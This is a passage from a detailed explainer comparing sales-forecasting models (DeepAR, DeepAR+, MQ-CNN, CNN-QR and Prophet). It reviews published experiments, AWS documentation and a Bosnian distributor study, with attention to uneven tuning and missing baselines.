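The choice of category determines how much the model shares across products. At AWS's default of ten numbers per category, 50 product categories add 500 parameters. Giving each of 100,000 products its own embedding adds a million, far more than the rest of the network, and training has to estimate each product's ten numbers from that product's sales alone. The model is then partly a per-product model and, like other such models, has too little data for new products. DeepAR's developers tested it with broad product categories for Amazon's large catalogue and individual identities for smaller datasets.

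### The original experiments

The developers tested DeepAR on three sets of product sales. They calculated the quantile loss for total sales over various spans of time, at the median and the 90% quantile. On average across the spans and both quantiles, DeepAR's loss was lower than that of the strongest earlier method by 6% on 1,046 car parts with 50 months of sales each, 23% on 39,700 Amazon products and 15% on 534,884 Amazon products. Training and forecasting for the largest set took under ten hours on one machine with a single graphics processor.

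The models compared with DeepAR were strong ones built for count data and fitted to each series separately. On the car parts, the best earlier method was a 2012 model by Snyder, Ord and Beaumont. According to *Effective Bayesian Modeling of Groups of Related Count Time Series* (2014), it updates expected demand by exponential smoothing, as older methods do, but outputs a negative binomial distribution.

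The best earlier method on the Amazon data came from *Bayesian Intermittent Demand Forecasting for Large Inventories* (Seeger, Salinas and Flunkert, 2016), and two of DeepAR's developers had helped to build it. *Approximate Bayesian Inference in Linear State Space Models for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (Seeger, Rangapuram and colleagues, 2017) presents an extended version. The method estimates the chance of no sales, then the chance of exactly one sale, and then uses a Poisson distribution for larger numbers. Each stage combines a smoothed level with the effects of holidays and price changes. In tests on daily sales of the same 39,700 products, its loss at the 90% quantile was 15% to 27% lower than that of a negative binomial model like Snyder's. The software fits the model to each product separately, but uses a little information from the rest of the catalogue. A penalty pulls each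 product's parameters towards shared values, and a product with fewer than seven usable days in a stage gets the shared values.

DeepAR's advantage was smallest on the smallest dataset, as one would expect if a network needs many series to learn from. But the datasets also differ in other ways, for example in that the car-parts data are monthly and the Amazon data are not. DeepAR gained less on the larger of the two Amazon datasets, which adds slow-moving products to the smaller one. Seeger and colleagues report zero sales on 83% of the larger set's product-days, compared with 46% in the smaller set. So adding series doesn't guarantee a bigger gain if they mostly contain zeros.

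The developers also trained two reduced versions of the network. One kept the negative binomial distribution but did not scale it or weight the choice of windows. The other used a normal distribution with a simpler form of scaling and chose windows with equal probability. The table shows average loss as a ratio to that of the best earlier method, which fits a separate model to each series, so values above 1 are worse than that method.

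| Dataset | DeepAR | Without scaling and weighted windows | With a normal distribution and even windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,046 car parts | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.19 |
| 39,700 Amazon products | 0.77 | 1.17 | 1.22 |
| 534,884 Amazon products | 0.85 | 0.93 | 1.01 |

On the middle dataset, a network trained on all 39,700 products without a correction for differences in scale was 17% worse than the per-series model. At the 90% quantile, which matters most for the newsvendor's order, it was 38% worse, while the full DeepAR was 22% better. Pooling the data was therefore not enough by itself. Scaling made little difference for the car parts, probably because they all sell in small numbers. The first reduced version leaves out both scaling and weighted windows, so the test doesn't separate their effects.

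These results also don't separate the benefit of pooling from the benefit of the LSTM, because none of the rivals on the sales data was a simpler global model. Outside researchers can't repeat the test on the two larger datasets, which are Amazon's internal records.

### A later test on sparse sales

Damato and colleagues supply part of the missing comparison. They trained DeepAR and several other global models on more than 40,000 series of sparse demand, ten times each with different random starting weights. One of the others was TiDE, a simpler network without recurrence that outputs the whole horizon at once. The scores are quantile losses relative to those of a product's own past quantiles, averaged together with a scaled squared error. Here is how much higher or lower DeepAR's average score was than TiDE's when both used a negative binomial distribution:

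| Data | DeepAR minus TiDE (above 0, TiDE is better) |
|---|---|
| Walmart, daily sales | 0.00 |
| Online shop, daily sales | 0.37 |
| Vehicles, monthly sales | −0.11 |
| Car parts, monthly sales | 0.07 |
| Royal Air Force spare parts, monthly demand | 0.04 |

The largest gap comes from the online shop dataset, which also has the highest scores. Per-series models mostly scored between 3 and 7 on it, but between 1 and 2 on the car parts dataset. The gap also depends on the distribution, and fell from 0.37 to 0.07 when both networks used a version of the negative binomial with a separate probability for zero sales.

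DeepAR was at a disadvantage in this test because it used 200 sample paths against TiDE's 10,000 samples, though it also received calendar inputs and sales from earlier periods, which helped it. Damato and colleagues did little tuning of any network. Even so, TiDE was at least as accurate on most of the datasets and ran faster, so the LSTM doesn't seem essential to DeepAR's success on sparse sales. Sharing weights across products and choosing a suitable distribution may explain most of that success.

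### What Amazon discloses about DeepAR+

DeepAR+ is the version of DeepAR in Amazon Forecast, and AWS calls it proprietary. The *Amazon Forecast Developer Guide* (AWS, 2024) lists its settings and refers readers to the original DeepAR paper for the mathematics. The guide describes the same basic method, in which a recurrent network with embeddings is trained on windows from all series, with several additions.

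Most importantly, DeepAR+ automatically receives sales from selected earlier dates. For a daily series, these dates are one, two, three and four weeks earlier and one year earlier. The network can therefore use last Christmas's sales even when its context is only a month long. In the original tests on Amazon sales, the network instead received a full year of weekly context, so its hidden state had to retain information about last Christmas for 52 steps.

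AWS also added a choice of distributions, including a piecewise-linear one that assumes no particular shape. The piecewise-linear distribution arrived in February 2020, together with an option to average several models from one training run. AWS's *Improve your training time, model stability and accuracy on Amazon Forecast* (2020) explains that neural networks often give different results each time they are trained, and that averaging makes them more stable. The default is one model, so users have to switch averaging on. AWS's separate SageMaker version of DeepAR has most of the same settings but lists neither the piecewise-linear distribution nor averaging.

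The guide doesn't mention scale factors or weighted windows. It describes training as drawing several random windows from each series, as does AWS's *How the DeepAR Algorithm Works* for the SageMaker version. Both products may well use the published scaling, but customers can't tell from the documentation. The omission matters because the network easily beat the per-series model on the 39,700 Amazon products with those two steps, but lost to it without them.

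DeepAR+ requires at least 300 observations in total, which three products with 100 weeks of sales each would provide. However, AWS recommends using hundreds of series.

The default distribution is Student's t, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. It handles occasional large orders well, but it is symmetric and allows fractional and negative sales. The negative binomial is a better choice for a shop with many products like saffron.

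## How does CNN-based quantile forecasting differ from DeepAR?

Like DeepAR, MQ-CNN is a single network that Amazon researchers built to train on many products at once. *A Multi-Horizon Quantile Recurrent Forecaster* (Wen, Torkkola and colleagues, 2017) describes it as one of a family of models, each with an encoder that summarises past sales and a decoder that turns the summary into a forecast. The encoder is an LSTM in MQ-RNN and a convolutional network in MQ-CNN. "MQ" stands for multi-horizon quantile, because the network outputs the quantiles for every week of the forecast at once, without assuming a distribution or simulating sales.

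### Dilated causal convolution

A convolution slides along a series and computes a weighted sum of nearby values, with the same weights at every position. The number of weights is called the kernel size. With a kernel size of 2, the output for this week might be 0.6 × this week's sales + 0.4 × last week's. A causal convolution uses only the current week and earlier ones, so it can't use the future sales it has to forecast. The network learns the weights, and each layer has many sets of them, called filters.

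A single layer with two weights covers two weeks. To cover more, the network stacks layers and increases the dilation, which is the distance between the values that a layer combines. With a dilation of 2, the second layer combines the first layer's outputs for this week and for two weeks ago. Each of those covers two weeks, so the second layer covers four. In general, the reach of the stack is

1 + (kernel size − 1) × (sum of the dilations).

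For a kernel size of 2, this gives:

| Layer | Dilation | Weeks covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 16 | 32 |
| 6 | 32 | 64 |

The software company Nixtla uses the first five layers by default in its open-source convolutional forecaster. Five layers are too few to capture a yearly cycle in weekly data, because forecasting next week from the same week last year requires data from 52 weeks back, which takes the sixth layer. *MQTransformer* (Eisenach, Patel and Madeka, 2022) lists dilations from 1 to 32 for an Amazon model that forecasts a year ahead.

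The six layers need only 12 weights per chain of filters, while one layer with the same reach would need 64. Information about last Christmas passes through six layers, compared with about 50 updates of the hidden state in an LSTM. But with a reach of 64 weeks, the convolutional network can't use data from the Christmas before last, while an LSTM has no fixed cut-off. Wen and colleagues also improved the LSTM's memory simply by adding the last 52 weeks of sales to its inputs. DeepAR+ does something similar with sales from selected earlier dates.

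### The two-part decoder

Suppose a shop forecasts sales of boxed chocolates for the next four weeks and plans a promotion in week 3. The decoder's "global" network receives the summary of past sales and the covariates for all four weeks, including the promotion. It outputs a short list of numbers for each week and one shared list for all four. The "local" network then runs once for each week. It combines the shared list with that week's own list and covariates, and outputs quantiles of that week's sales, such as 10%, 50% and 90%.

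The local network uses the same weights for every week, so what it has learned from promotions one week ahead also applies to promotions three weeks ahead. It can produce a sharp spike in the forecast for the promotion week. If the promotion is in week 3, the global network can lower the forecast for week 2, when some customers may be waiting for it. Wen and colleagues found in practice that distant events can affect nearer weeks in this way. DeepAR processes the weeks in order, so when it forecasts week 2 it hasn't yet received the information about the week 3 promotion. To account for this effect, the user would have to add a covariate such as "weeks until the next promotion".

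Training the CNN-based model minimizes the quantile loss, summed over all quantiles, future weeks and forecast dates. A model that forecasts three quantiles for 52 weeks outputs 156 forecasts at a time. If the 10%, 50% and 90% quantile forecasts for one week are 6, 10 and 18 boxes and the shop sells 14, the losses are 0.8, 2 and 0.4, for a total of 3.2. A company that orders up to the 90% quantile can give that quantile more weight in the total. DeepAR instead maximizes the likelihood of the observed demand under an assumed distribution. If that distribution has the wrong shape, the 90% quantile can be wrong even when the average is right.

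### Totals and crossing quantiles

Adding up weekly quantiles doesn't give the quantile of total demand over several weeks. DeepAR can estimate that quantile from its sample paths because they capture how demand in different weeks is related, which MQ-CNN's outputs do not.

Kan, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Multivariate Quantile Function Forecaster*, tested this by training each model on 500 artificial series with a known correlation between periods and drawing 200 sample paths from each. The paths from MQ-CNN had almost no correlation between periods, while DeepAR's reproduced the true pattern reasonably well. On real data, DeepAR forecast the total over the whole horizon better for road traffic, but MQ-CNN's error on the total was 24% lower for electricity use. Modelling the correlation between periods evidently doesn't help much if the forecasts for the individual periods are poor.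 A shop that always orders for four weeks could train MQ-CNN directly on four-week totals, but the model would need new outputs if the ordering period changed.

MQ-CNN's quantiles can also cross. It calculates each one separately, so it can forecast a median of 12 boxes and a 90% quantile of 11, even though a 90% quantile can't be lower than the median. Sorting the outputs restores the order but doesn't show which of them was wrong. DeepAR's quantiles can't cross because they all come from the same set of simulated values.

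### Direct and recursive forecasting

DeepAR's week-by-week simulation is called recursive forecasting, while MQ-CNN uses direct forecasting. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) also describes a version of direct forecasting with a separate output network for each future period. MQ-CNN instead uses one local network with the same weights for every week.

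The usual argument for direct forecasting is that recursive errors accumulate. If a model's forecast is always 5% below its latest input, its forecast ten weeks ahead will be 40% too low, because 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.6. Kan and colleagues measured quantile loss at several distances for hourly electricity use:

| Hours ahead | DeepAR | MQ-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.125 |
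| 10 | 0.059 | 0.117 |
| 15 | 0.074 | 0.094 |
| 20 | 0.089 | 0.062 |

DeepAR's loss more than triples, and MQ-CNN has the lower loss by hour 20. For monthly series from M4, a forecasting competition with 100,000 series, the two are level at ten months and MQ-CNN is ahead at 15. Both results fit the argument about accumulating errors, but also show that DeepAR, the recursive model, can be much better at short range.

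Direct forecasting isn't always less biased than recursive forecasting. Green, Day and Abdallah (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, show that the two strategies have the same bias when the model is linear. For example, a recursive model that multiplies sales by 0.9 each week multiplies them by 0.81 over two weeks, and a direct model can learn 0.81 just as well. But a nonlinear model that feeds its output back into itself can sometimes represent more complicated patterns than it could in one step. Recursive forecasting can then have lower bias but higher variance, and which strategy is more accurate depends on the data.

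### Forking sequences

DeepAR is trained on windows cut from sales histories, and it forecasts from one date in each window. Wen and colleagues avoid cutting histories into windows by using a method they call forking sequences. As the encoder moves along a product's history, it produces a summary for every week. The training program applies the same decoder to each summary to forecast from every week, and adds up all the losses in one pass. If a product has 104 weeks of sales, a 52-week forecast from week 100 has only four weeks of actual sales to compare with, so the program scores those four and ignores the rest.

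Potosnak, Wolff and colleagues (2025), in *Forking-Sequences*, explain why this should help. Each training step adjusts the weights based on an average over many forecast dates, and the random error in that average shrinks with more dates if forecasts far apart in time are roughly independent. The team, most of them at Amazon, tested the method on 16 datasets from the M1, M3, M4 and Tourism forecasting competitions, changing only the encoder and the training method. Compared with training on windows, forking sequences reduced the error by a median of 29% with a convolutional encoder and 49% with an LSTM.

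When trained on windows, the convolutional network did worse than exponential smoothing, which fits each series separately, on 15 of the 16 datasets. When trained with forking sequences, it did better on 12. Sharing data across series was therefore not enough to beat the per-series method. DeepAR likewise needed scaling and weighted windows to beat it on the 39,700 Amazon products. The LSTM did worse than exponential smoothing on all 16 datasets even with forking sequences, but it had MQ-RNN's decoder, so the result doesn't apply directly to DeepAR.

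Forking sequences are partly a way to save computation. Potosnak and colleagues note that training on larger batches of windows would also reduce the random error, but would take more computation. Forking sequences also affected volatility, which is how much forecasts change from one date to the next without becoming more accurate. Volatility fell by a median of 35% with the convolutional encoder but rose by 75% with the LSTM. A shop that revises its orders every week would want to measure volatility, because needless revisions also disrupt its suppliers.

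### The test on Amazon products

Wen and colleagues tested their models on weekly sales of about 60,000 Amazon products. They trained on data from 2012 to 2015 and made forecasts from each of the 52 weeks of 2016, up to 52 weeks ahead. To see which design choices mattered, they started with MQ-RNN and changed it in several ways:

| Change to MQ-RNN | Result |
|---|---|
| Log-Gaussian distribution instead of quantiles | 80% intervals almost twice as wide on average |
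| One random forecast date per series instead of forking sequences | Less accurate, with more erratic training |
| Log-Gaussian distribution, one forecast date and recursive forecasting | Less accurate overall, but no extra disadvantage at long horizons |
| Last 52 weeks of sales as added inputs | More accurate |
| Convolutional encoder (MQ-CNN) | Most accurate of all |

The log-Gaussian variant assumes that log(sales + 1) follows a normal distribution. Wen and colleagues suspected that this distribution did not fit the data well, particularly in the tails. Their result shows that a poor choice of distribution can make forecasts worse, but DeepAR normally uses the negative binomial for sales counts, which might have done better.

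The researchers had expected the recursive model, their stand-in for DeepAR, to do worse at long horizons. It didn't, although its forecasts were usually flat, which they attributed to too much dependence on the previous week's estimate. The model differs from DeepAR in two important ways: it uses the log-Gaussian distribution, and it feeds back the estimated mean instead of random draws. Eisenach and colleagues later cited the test as evidence that MQ-CNN beats DeepAR, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports.

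MQ-CNN's lead over the LSTM versions is also uncertain. Wen and colleagues kept the other settings the same as far as possible when they modified MQ-RNN, but MQ-CNN was too different to use the same settings. They warn that the choice of settings may have confounded the comparison.

They also trained MQ-RNN on single series, using data from a 2014 energy forecasting competition. Its average quantile loss was lower than the winner's for both electricity prices (2.63 against 2.72) and electricity load (7.43 against 7.45). The researchers ran these tests after the competition but report little tuning. So a neural network can work well as a per-series model, at least with several years of hourly data. A product with weekly sales has only 52 values a year, compared with 8,760 for an hourly series.

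### Later comparisons with DeepAR

Eisenach and colleagues compared several models on public data, including sales from Favorita, a grocery chain in Ecuador. Its dataset has about 135,000 combinations of product and shop, and the task was to forecast the logarithm of sales for the next 30 days from the previous 90. The table shows quantile loss, where lower is better:

| Data | DeepAR, median | MQ-CNN, median | DeepAR, 90% | MQ-CNN, 90% |
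|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery sales | 0.574 | 0.269 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Electricity | 0.075 | 0.076 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| Traffic | 0.161 | 0.115 | 0.099 | 0.077 |
| Financial volatility | 0.050 | 0.042 | 0.024 | 0.020 |

On grocery sales, MQ-CNN's loss is about half of DeepAR's, but MQ-CNN was trained on far more data. Eisenach and colleagues copied the DeepAR scores from an earlier paper, where that model was trained on 450,000 samples. Forking sequences allowed MQ-CNN to train on all 20 million. Data volume probably explains only part of the gap, though. When the team trained their newer model, MQTransformer, on 450,000 samples without forking sequences, its loss rose by only about 3%.

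Comparing DeepAR with MQ-RNN is fairer, because both models' scores come from the same earlier paper. MQ-RNN's loss on grocery sales was 0.379 at the median and 0.152 at the 90th percentile, both about a third lower than DeepAR's. Since both models have recurrent encoders, the difference suggests that direct quantile forecasting helped on this dataset even without a convolutional encoder.

The results of Kan and colleagues, also from a largely Amazon team, look quite different. These scores are averages over nine quantiles:

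| Data | DeepAR | MQ-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, hourly | 0.070 | 0.086 |
| Traffic, hourly | 0.131 | 0.993 |
| M4, daily | 0.039 | 0.027 |
| M4, weekly | 0.054 | 0.065 |
| M4, monthly | 0.113 | 0.120 |
| M4, yearly | 0.118 | 0.115 |

Forecasting zero for every hour would score exactly 1 on this measure, so MQ-CNN's 0.993 on traffic means it learned almost nothing useful. That looks like a training failure, since MQ-CNN did well on the traffic data in the other test. Kan and colleagues used the default settings of GluonTS, an open-source forecasting library from Amazon. In AutoGluon, the GluonTS version of MQ-CNN has three convolutional layers by default, with dilations of 1, 3 and 5. Eisenach and colleagues used six layers on traffic and tried several network sizes and learning rates.

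The two tests therefore don't show that either model is better in general. MQ-CNN did better on the only retail dataset, but with far more training data, and DeepAR was more reliable with default settings. A company that can't spend time on tuning should give weight to the second result.

Amazon's researchers have also found a weakness in MQ-CNN, which compresses the past into one summary and may therefore lose what happened during a promotion many months ago. MQTransformer can instead look up the earlier weeks most similar to the one it is forecasting. On about two million Amazon products, it reduced the loss at the 90% quantile by 5.5% overall and by up to 33% in seasonal peaks.

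### What is known about CNN-QR

CNN-QR is Amazon Forecast's proprietary convolutional forecaster. According to the AWS documentation, it trains one global model with a causal convolutional encoder and a quantile decoder, which is the same general design as MQ-CNN. The documentation describes training on pairs of adjacent windows but doesn't mention forking sequences.

CNN-QR can use covariates with unknown future values because its encoder and decoder can take different inputs. For example, the encoder can use past visits to a product's web page even if the decoder doesn't. DeepAR uses the same network for past and future weeks and needs the same inputs in both, so the shop would have to forecast the visits first. CNN-QR's automatic tuning also tests whether covariates and item metadata improve accuracy before including them.

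DeepAR+ automatically receives sales from a year ago, but CNN-QR doesn't, so it needs a longer context. AWS gives a typical range of 2 to 12 times the horizon. For a four-week forecast, that is at most 48 weeks, which stops just short of the same four weeks last year. The model still receives the week of the year and can learn seasonal patterns that products share, but a shop that wants it to use each product's own sales from last Christmas needs a longer context, up to the maximum of 500 periods.

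A user who requests the mean from CNN-QR gets the median instead, which is often zero for slow sellers. A shop with 1,000 products that each sell an average of 0.3 units a week can expect to sell 300 units a week, but the medians may add up to zero.

Amazon Web Services' announcement of CNN-QR, *Amazon Forecast can now use Convolutional Neural Networks*, claims that the algorithm is up to 30% more accurate than the service's existing algorithms and trains up to twice as fast. The 30% is a best case, and the announcement doesn't name the dataset, error measure or competing algorithm behind it. It also quotes an Indian grocery chain, More, which found CNN-QR 1.7 times as accurate as its own system for fresh produce, but doesn't say how the chain measured accuracy. Another retailer can't use either figure to estimate how much CNN-QR would improve on DeepAR+ for its products.

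## What happened when the three were tested on the same sales data?

*Comparison Analysis of Facebook's Prophet, Amazon's DeepAR+ and CNN-QR Algorithms* (Žunić, Korjenić and colleagues, 2021) tested all three methods on the sales of a large distributor in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The researchers knew of no earlier study that had tested all three on real sales. They all worked at Info Studio, a Sarajevo software company that funded the research and had already built a forecasting system on Prophet.

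Žunić, Korjenić and colleagues (2020), in *Application of Facebook's Prophet Algorithm for Successful Sales Forecasting*, had tested the Prophet-based system on the 200 items with the highest revenue at a Bosnian retailer. Each item needed 39 months of sales: 24 to fit the model, 12 for repeated backtests and three to score the last quarterly forecast. Only 113 of the 200 items qualified. The monthly MAPE was under 30% for about half of those items, and the quarterly MAPE was under 30% for about 70% of them. The team named items with less than 24 months of history as the system's main limitation. Amazon's global models were an obvious next step because they can use other items' sales to forecast sales of a new item.

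### The data and the backtests

The 2021 study used monthly sales of the 50 leading items of one brand, which made up 99% of the brand's sales. The distributor sold them through four organisational units, such as warehouses, so there were at most 200 series. *Real-world sales forecasting benchmark data* (Žunić, 2021) gives the period as March 2014 to March 2021. The models also received each item's average monthly price and the dates of local holidays.

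Each backtest trained on at least 18 months of sales, then moved forward one month at a time for six to 12 steps. An item with 27 months of sales could have nine steps, and any item with at least 30 months had the full 12. Twelve steps gave 12 monthly errors and ten quarterly ones, but the quarters overlapped, so the ten contain only about as much information as four separate quarters would. The team ran the backtests on its own system because Amazon Forecast allowed no more than five.

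The team scored the forecasts with WAPE rather than MAPE because some items sold almost nothing in certain months. If an item sells 12,000 units over the 12 test months, a monthly WAPE of 0.2 means that the monthly errors add up to 2,400 units, an average of 200 a month.

Two features of the data affect how far the scores apply to real planning. Prophet and DeepAR+ need future values for every covariate, so each forecast month needed a price. The paper doesn't explain where those prices came from. If they were the actual averages, the forecasts used information about discounts that a planner might not have had in advance. The paper also shows a typical fast-moving product that was out of stock on 84 of 395 days, but describes no correction for stockouts, so the models were probably trained and scored on sales that were sometimes well below demand.

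### Items with long histories

Žunić and colleagues counted an item as having a long history if it had at least 24 months of sales. They published most of the results as charts and gave these approximate figures in the text:

| | Prophet | DeepAR+ | CNN-QR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the most important items with a monthly WAPE under 0.2 | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Most accurate one month ahead, top 10 items | 75% | 15% | 10% |
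| Most accurate one month ahead, top 50 items | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Most accurate on quarterly forecasts, top 50 items | about a third | about a third | about a third |

Prophet did best on the items that earned the most revenue, and its lead was largest in forecasts one month ahead. Its errors were larger for items that earned less.

The averages for the top 50 items include the top 10, so they understate how much Prophet's lead shrank among the other 40. If every item sold in all four units, the top 10 had 40 series, and Prophet was the most accurate model for about 30 of them. It was the most accurate for about 100 of all 200 series, so it led in about 70 of the 160 series outside the top 10, or 44%. One of Amazon's models was the most accurate for the other 56%.

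That doesn't mean a company would have done better with a global model on those items. Amazon had two of the three models in the comparison, so it would be expected to get two-thirds of the wins if all three were equally good, and the quarterly results for the top 50 fit that. To benefit from Amazon's wins, the company would also have to know in advance which of the two models to use for each item. Counting wins also ignores their size, and a method that wins narrowly on most series can still lose by a wide margin on the others.

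The team did no significance test, but chance is an unlikely explanation for Prophet's lead in the top 10. If the methods were equally good and the four units always agreed on the winner for an item, the top 10 would give only ten independent results, and Prophet would win seven or more of them about 2% of the time. A greater worry is that most of the forecasts covered the same 12 months. If that year happened to suit Prophet, Prophet would have had an advantage on every item.

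### Items with short histories

For items with short histories, Amazon's models were more accurate than Prophet. They did about as well as on the long histories, while Prophet did much worse. Žunić and colleagues call the difference "incomparable", but show it only in charts.

The 2021 study doesn't give the number of items in this test, only that there were far fewer than in the first. More than 90% of the 200 items were active and had long histories, which leaves fewer than 20, and some of those were inactive. In the retailer's catalogue from the 2020 study, by contrast, 87 of the top 200 items had too little history or no recent sales. The brand in the 2021 study therefore provides little evidence about new products.

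It is also unclear how the team tested these items. Its scheme needs at least 24 months of data, 18 for training and six for testing, but items with a short history have less than 24. The team must have shortened either the training period or the test, but it doesn't report which. With fewer than six test months, a single unusual month could determine an item's WAPE.

Prophet's settings matter more for the short histories than for the long ones. By default, Prophet leaves out the yearly pattern when it has less than two years of data, so it can't forecast a December peak. If the team's settings switched the pattern on, Prophet had to estimate it from at most two sales figures for each calendar month, and often from only one. Either the missing pattern or the lack of data to estimate it could explain the poor forecasts. A user could avoid the second problem by changing a setting.

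Even so, the direction of the result is believable. The training data for a network trained on the brand's older items includes many Decembers, while a 15-month history gives Prophet one or two. The study gives no reliable estimate of how large the network's advantage is or how old an item is when it disappears.

According to the paper's abstract, Amazon's models are also better for items that sell rarely, but the team didn't test this separately. It ranked items by revenue, and an expensive item can earn a lot from few sales. Also, few of a popular brand's 50 leading items are likely to have long runs of zeros in their monthly sales.

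Based on these results, the team proposes using Prophet for frequently sold items with long histories and Amazon's models for everything else. The rule is worth trying, but the team didn't test it on later months to see whether it was more accurate than using one method for all items.

### The pandemic year

Žunić and colleagues also compared errors on the most popular items in the first 12 months of COVID-19 with errors in the 12 months before. Errors were slightly lower during the pandemic. The researchers attributed this to the longer sales histories available by then, and concluded that their approach adapts quickly to unexpected changes.

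Prophet is unlikely to have adapted quickly to the pandemic. By default, its trend can't change slope in the last 20% of the sales history, which is about 17 months for an item with seven years of sales. Unless the team had changed that setting, a forecast made in September 2020 couldn't include a change of trend that began with the pandemic. A simpler explanation is that monthly sales of this brand's most popular items didn't change much. The test doesn't show that any of the methods would have worked for distributors whose sales collapsed or doubled in 2020.

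The data end in March 2021, so the last 12 backtest steps fall almost entirely within the pandemic. The team probably used the latest 12 months for its main test, in which case Prophet's lead also comes from that year.

### Unequal settings

Both of Amazon's models ran with default settings. Prophet ran with a single set of settings for all items, which an analyst had chosen for the 2020 study. Neither paper lists the values.

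Žunić and colleagues fairly point out that nobody tuned these settings on the test data, so Prophet wasn't overfitted to it. But settings chosen for monthly sales in Bosnia could still suit other monthly sales in Bosnia better than defaults meant for every kind of data. The two datasets may even come from the same company. The earlier study's sales from 2010 to 2018 are in *Real-world sales forecasting benchmark data* (Žunić, 2019), which describes its source in the same words as the 2021 dataset does.

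The team could have tuned Amazon's models too, since AWS offers automatic tuning for both. Context length may have been especially important for CNN-QR, because with less than 12 months of context the model couldn't have used an item's own sales from the previous December. This might be why it did worse than DeepAR+ on the most important items, though the paper doesn't report the context length.

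The networks also had little training data. The 200 series had up to 85 monthly values each, and some were shorter, so there were fewer than 17,000 sales figures in total. All the series came from one brand, and the published files contain no item metadata such as product type, which would have helped a network tell the items apart. DeepAR's lead over the best per-series method was small even on the car parts dataset in its original tests, which had five times as many series.

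### No simple baseline

The comparison included no simple method, so we can't tell whether a WAPE of 0.2 was hard to achieve. Repeating last year's sales for the same month might have done as well. AWS states that DeepAR outperforms ARIMA and exponential smoothing when a dataset has hundreds of related series, but the Bosnian study included neither of those two methods, so its results can't confirm or contradict this.

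Other tests on retail data show why the omission matters. *A Comparative Study on Forecasting of Retail Sales* (2022) compared 28-day forecasts for 100 products in each of three categories, using data from M5, a forecasting competition based on Walmart's sales. The root mean squared error was 1.10 for ARIMA, 1.19 for LightGBM (a method based on decision trees) and 6.97 for Prophet. Prophet did worst on household products, where its error was 11.29 and ARIMA's was 0.84. A gap that large suggests that some of Prophet's forecasts failed completely, because squaring the errors gives a few huge misses a lot of weight.

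In *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework* (2026), by contrast, Prophet was more accurate than several versions of ARIMA and a random forest on a retail dataset, but less accurate on a financial one. Both differences were significant at the 1% level in a Diebold-Mariano test, which checks whether the gap between two methods' errors is larger than chance would produce. Since Prophet can come first or last against simple methods on retail data, beating DeepAR+ doesn't prove that its forecasts were good.

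The Bosnian study also scored only single-figure forecasts, although all three methods can produce the quantiles that a shop needs to set its orders.

Žunić released the dataset with no restrictions on its use, so anyone can fill these gaps, but nobody appears to have published a re-analysis.

### Other tests of Prophet against DeepAR on sales

Three other tests compared Prophet with DeepAR on sales, without CNN-QR. Prophet won two of them.

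*Prophet vs DeepAR*, a Towards Data Science article, describes a test by Crisp, a company that sells forecasts to the food industry. Crisp forecast demand for 1,000 food products a week ahead from 12 dates. Each product had between three months and three years of sales history. Crisp scored the forecasts with its own measure of business losses, which weights forecasts that are too high and too low differently. The losses were about 890,000 units with Prophet and 1.5 million with DeepAR, or 41% lower with Prophet.

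Crisp had tuned Prophet's settings on its most popular product, but left most of DeepAR's at their defaults. It also trained DeepAR to forecast 90 days ahead but scored only the first seven. The team suspected that giving DeepAR each product's retail category was also a problem, because categories such as dairy contained products with very different demand. Some products had only a few months of history, which should have favoured DeepAR, but the article doesn't report their results separately. It also doesn't explain the measure in enough detail for others to check it.

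*Including the effect of retail product characteristics on retail sales forecasting* (Miguel, 2022), a master's thesis at the University of Porto, used the M5 data. The fairest comparison is on 70 series, each the total sales of one department in one shop. For the quarter of series with the lowest sales, the average MASE was 0.83 for Prophet and 1.05 for the better version of DeepAR. For the quarter with the highest sales, it was 0.58 and 0.67.

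Again, the tuning was uneven. Miguel tried 16 combinations of settings for Prophet on each series and kept the best, but used DeepAR's defaults with a shortened training run. He scored Prophet on a single date, which he had also used to choose its settings, so Prophet had an advantage that no real forecaster would have. He averaged DeepAR's scores over four dates.

The thesis also tested single products, but Prophet's sample had 45 product-and-state series and DeepAR's had 900. Prophet had the lower error in three of the four sales groups. In the fourth, Prophet was tested on only three series, and its average MASE was 42 because it missed sudden jumps in sales.

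Prophet took more than 13.5 hours for the 70 series, mostly because of tuning, while DeepAR took about ten minutes. Miguel concludes from these times that Prophet is too slow for a large retailer. But Prophet's time included fitting 64 trial models per series, which took about 700 seconds, or 11 seconds per model. Fitting one model per series would have taken about 13 minutes in total, not much longer than DeepAR.

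### A test with equal tuning

DeepAR performed best in the largest and most careful of these tests. *A Worrying Analysis of Probabilistic Time-series Models for Sales Forecasting* (Jung, Kwak and colleagues, 2020) used daily sales of 6,032 shops on the website of Naver, a South Korean internet company. Each series covered nearly five years, and the paper included only shops that had made sales every day since the start of 2019. Prophet did best in Bosnia on long, steady histories like these.

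The team tried 72 settings for Prophet and 72 for DeepAR, and forecast seven days ahead in ten separate test periods. The quantile loss in the table is the average for the 10% and 90% quantiles, and lower is better in every column:

| Method | Root mean squared error | MAPE | Quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 72.2 | 26.7% | – |
| Linear regression | 73.2 | 30.0% | – |
| DeepAR | 76.7 | 28.4% | 0.132 |
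| Seasonal ARIMA | 79.1 | 31.8% | 0.165 |
| Moving average | 79.3 | 34.8% | – |
| Prophet | 82.2 | 41.5% | 0.194 |

Prophet came last on all three measures, behind even an average of the past few days' sales. DeepAR's quantile loss was 32% lower than Prophet's. DeepAR's lead in root mean squared error is less certain, because both methods' errors varied by about 18 between test periods. The difference in MAPE is much larger than the variation between periods.

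Jung and colleagues blame Prophet's result on its failure to use recent sales directly. Many shops had uneven, inconsistent seasonal patterns, which a fixed curve can't follow, and the seven-day horizon made this weakness worse. The team also gave Prophet no holidays, because it couldn't identify all the events that affected the shops. In Bosnia, Prophet had data on holidays and prices, and it forecast monthly totals, in which much of the day-to-day variation cancels out.

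DeepAR's accuracy depended on its settings. Without scaling, its root mean squared error averaged 94, worse than Prophet's. A simple neural network with only past sales as input gave better single-value forecasts than DeepAR, so a company that doesn't need quantiles might not need DeepAR.

Here are the four tests together:

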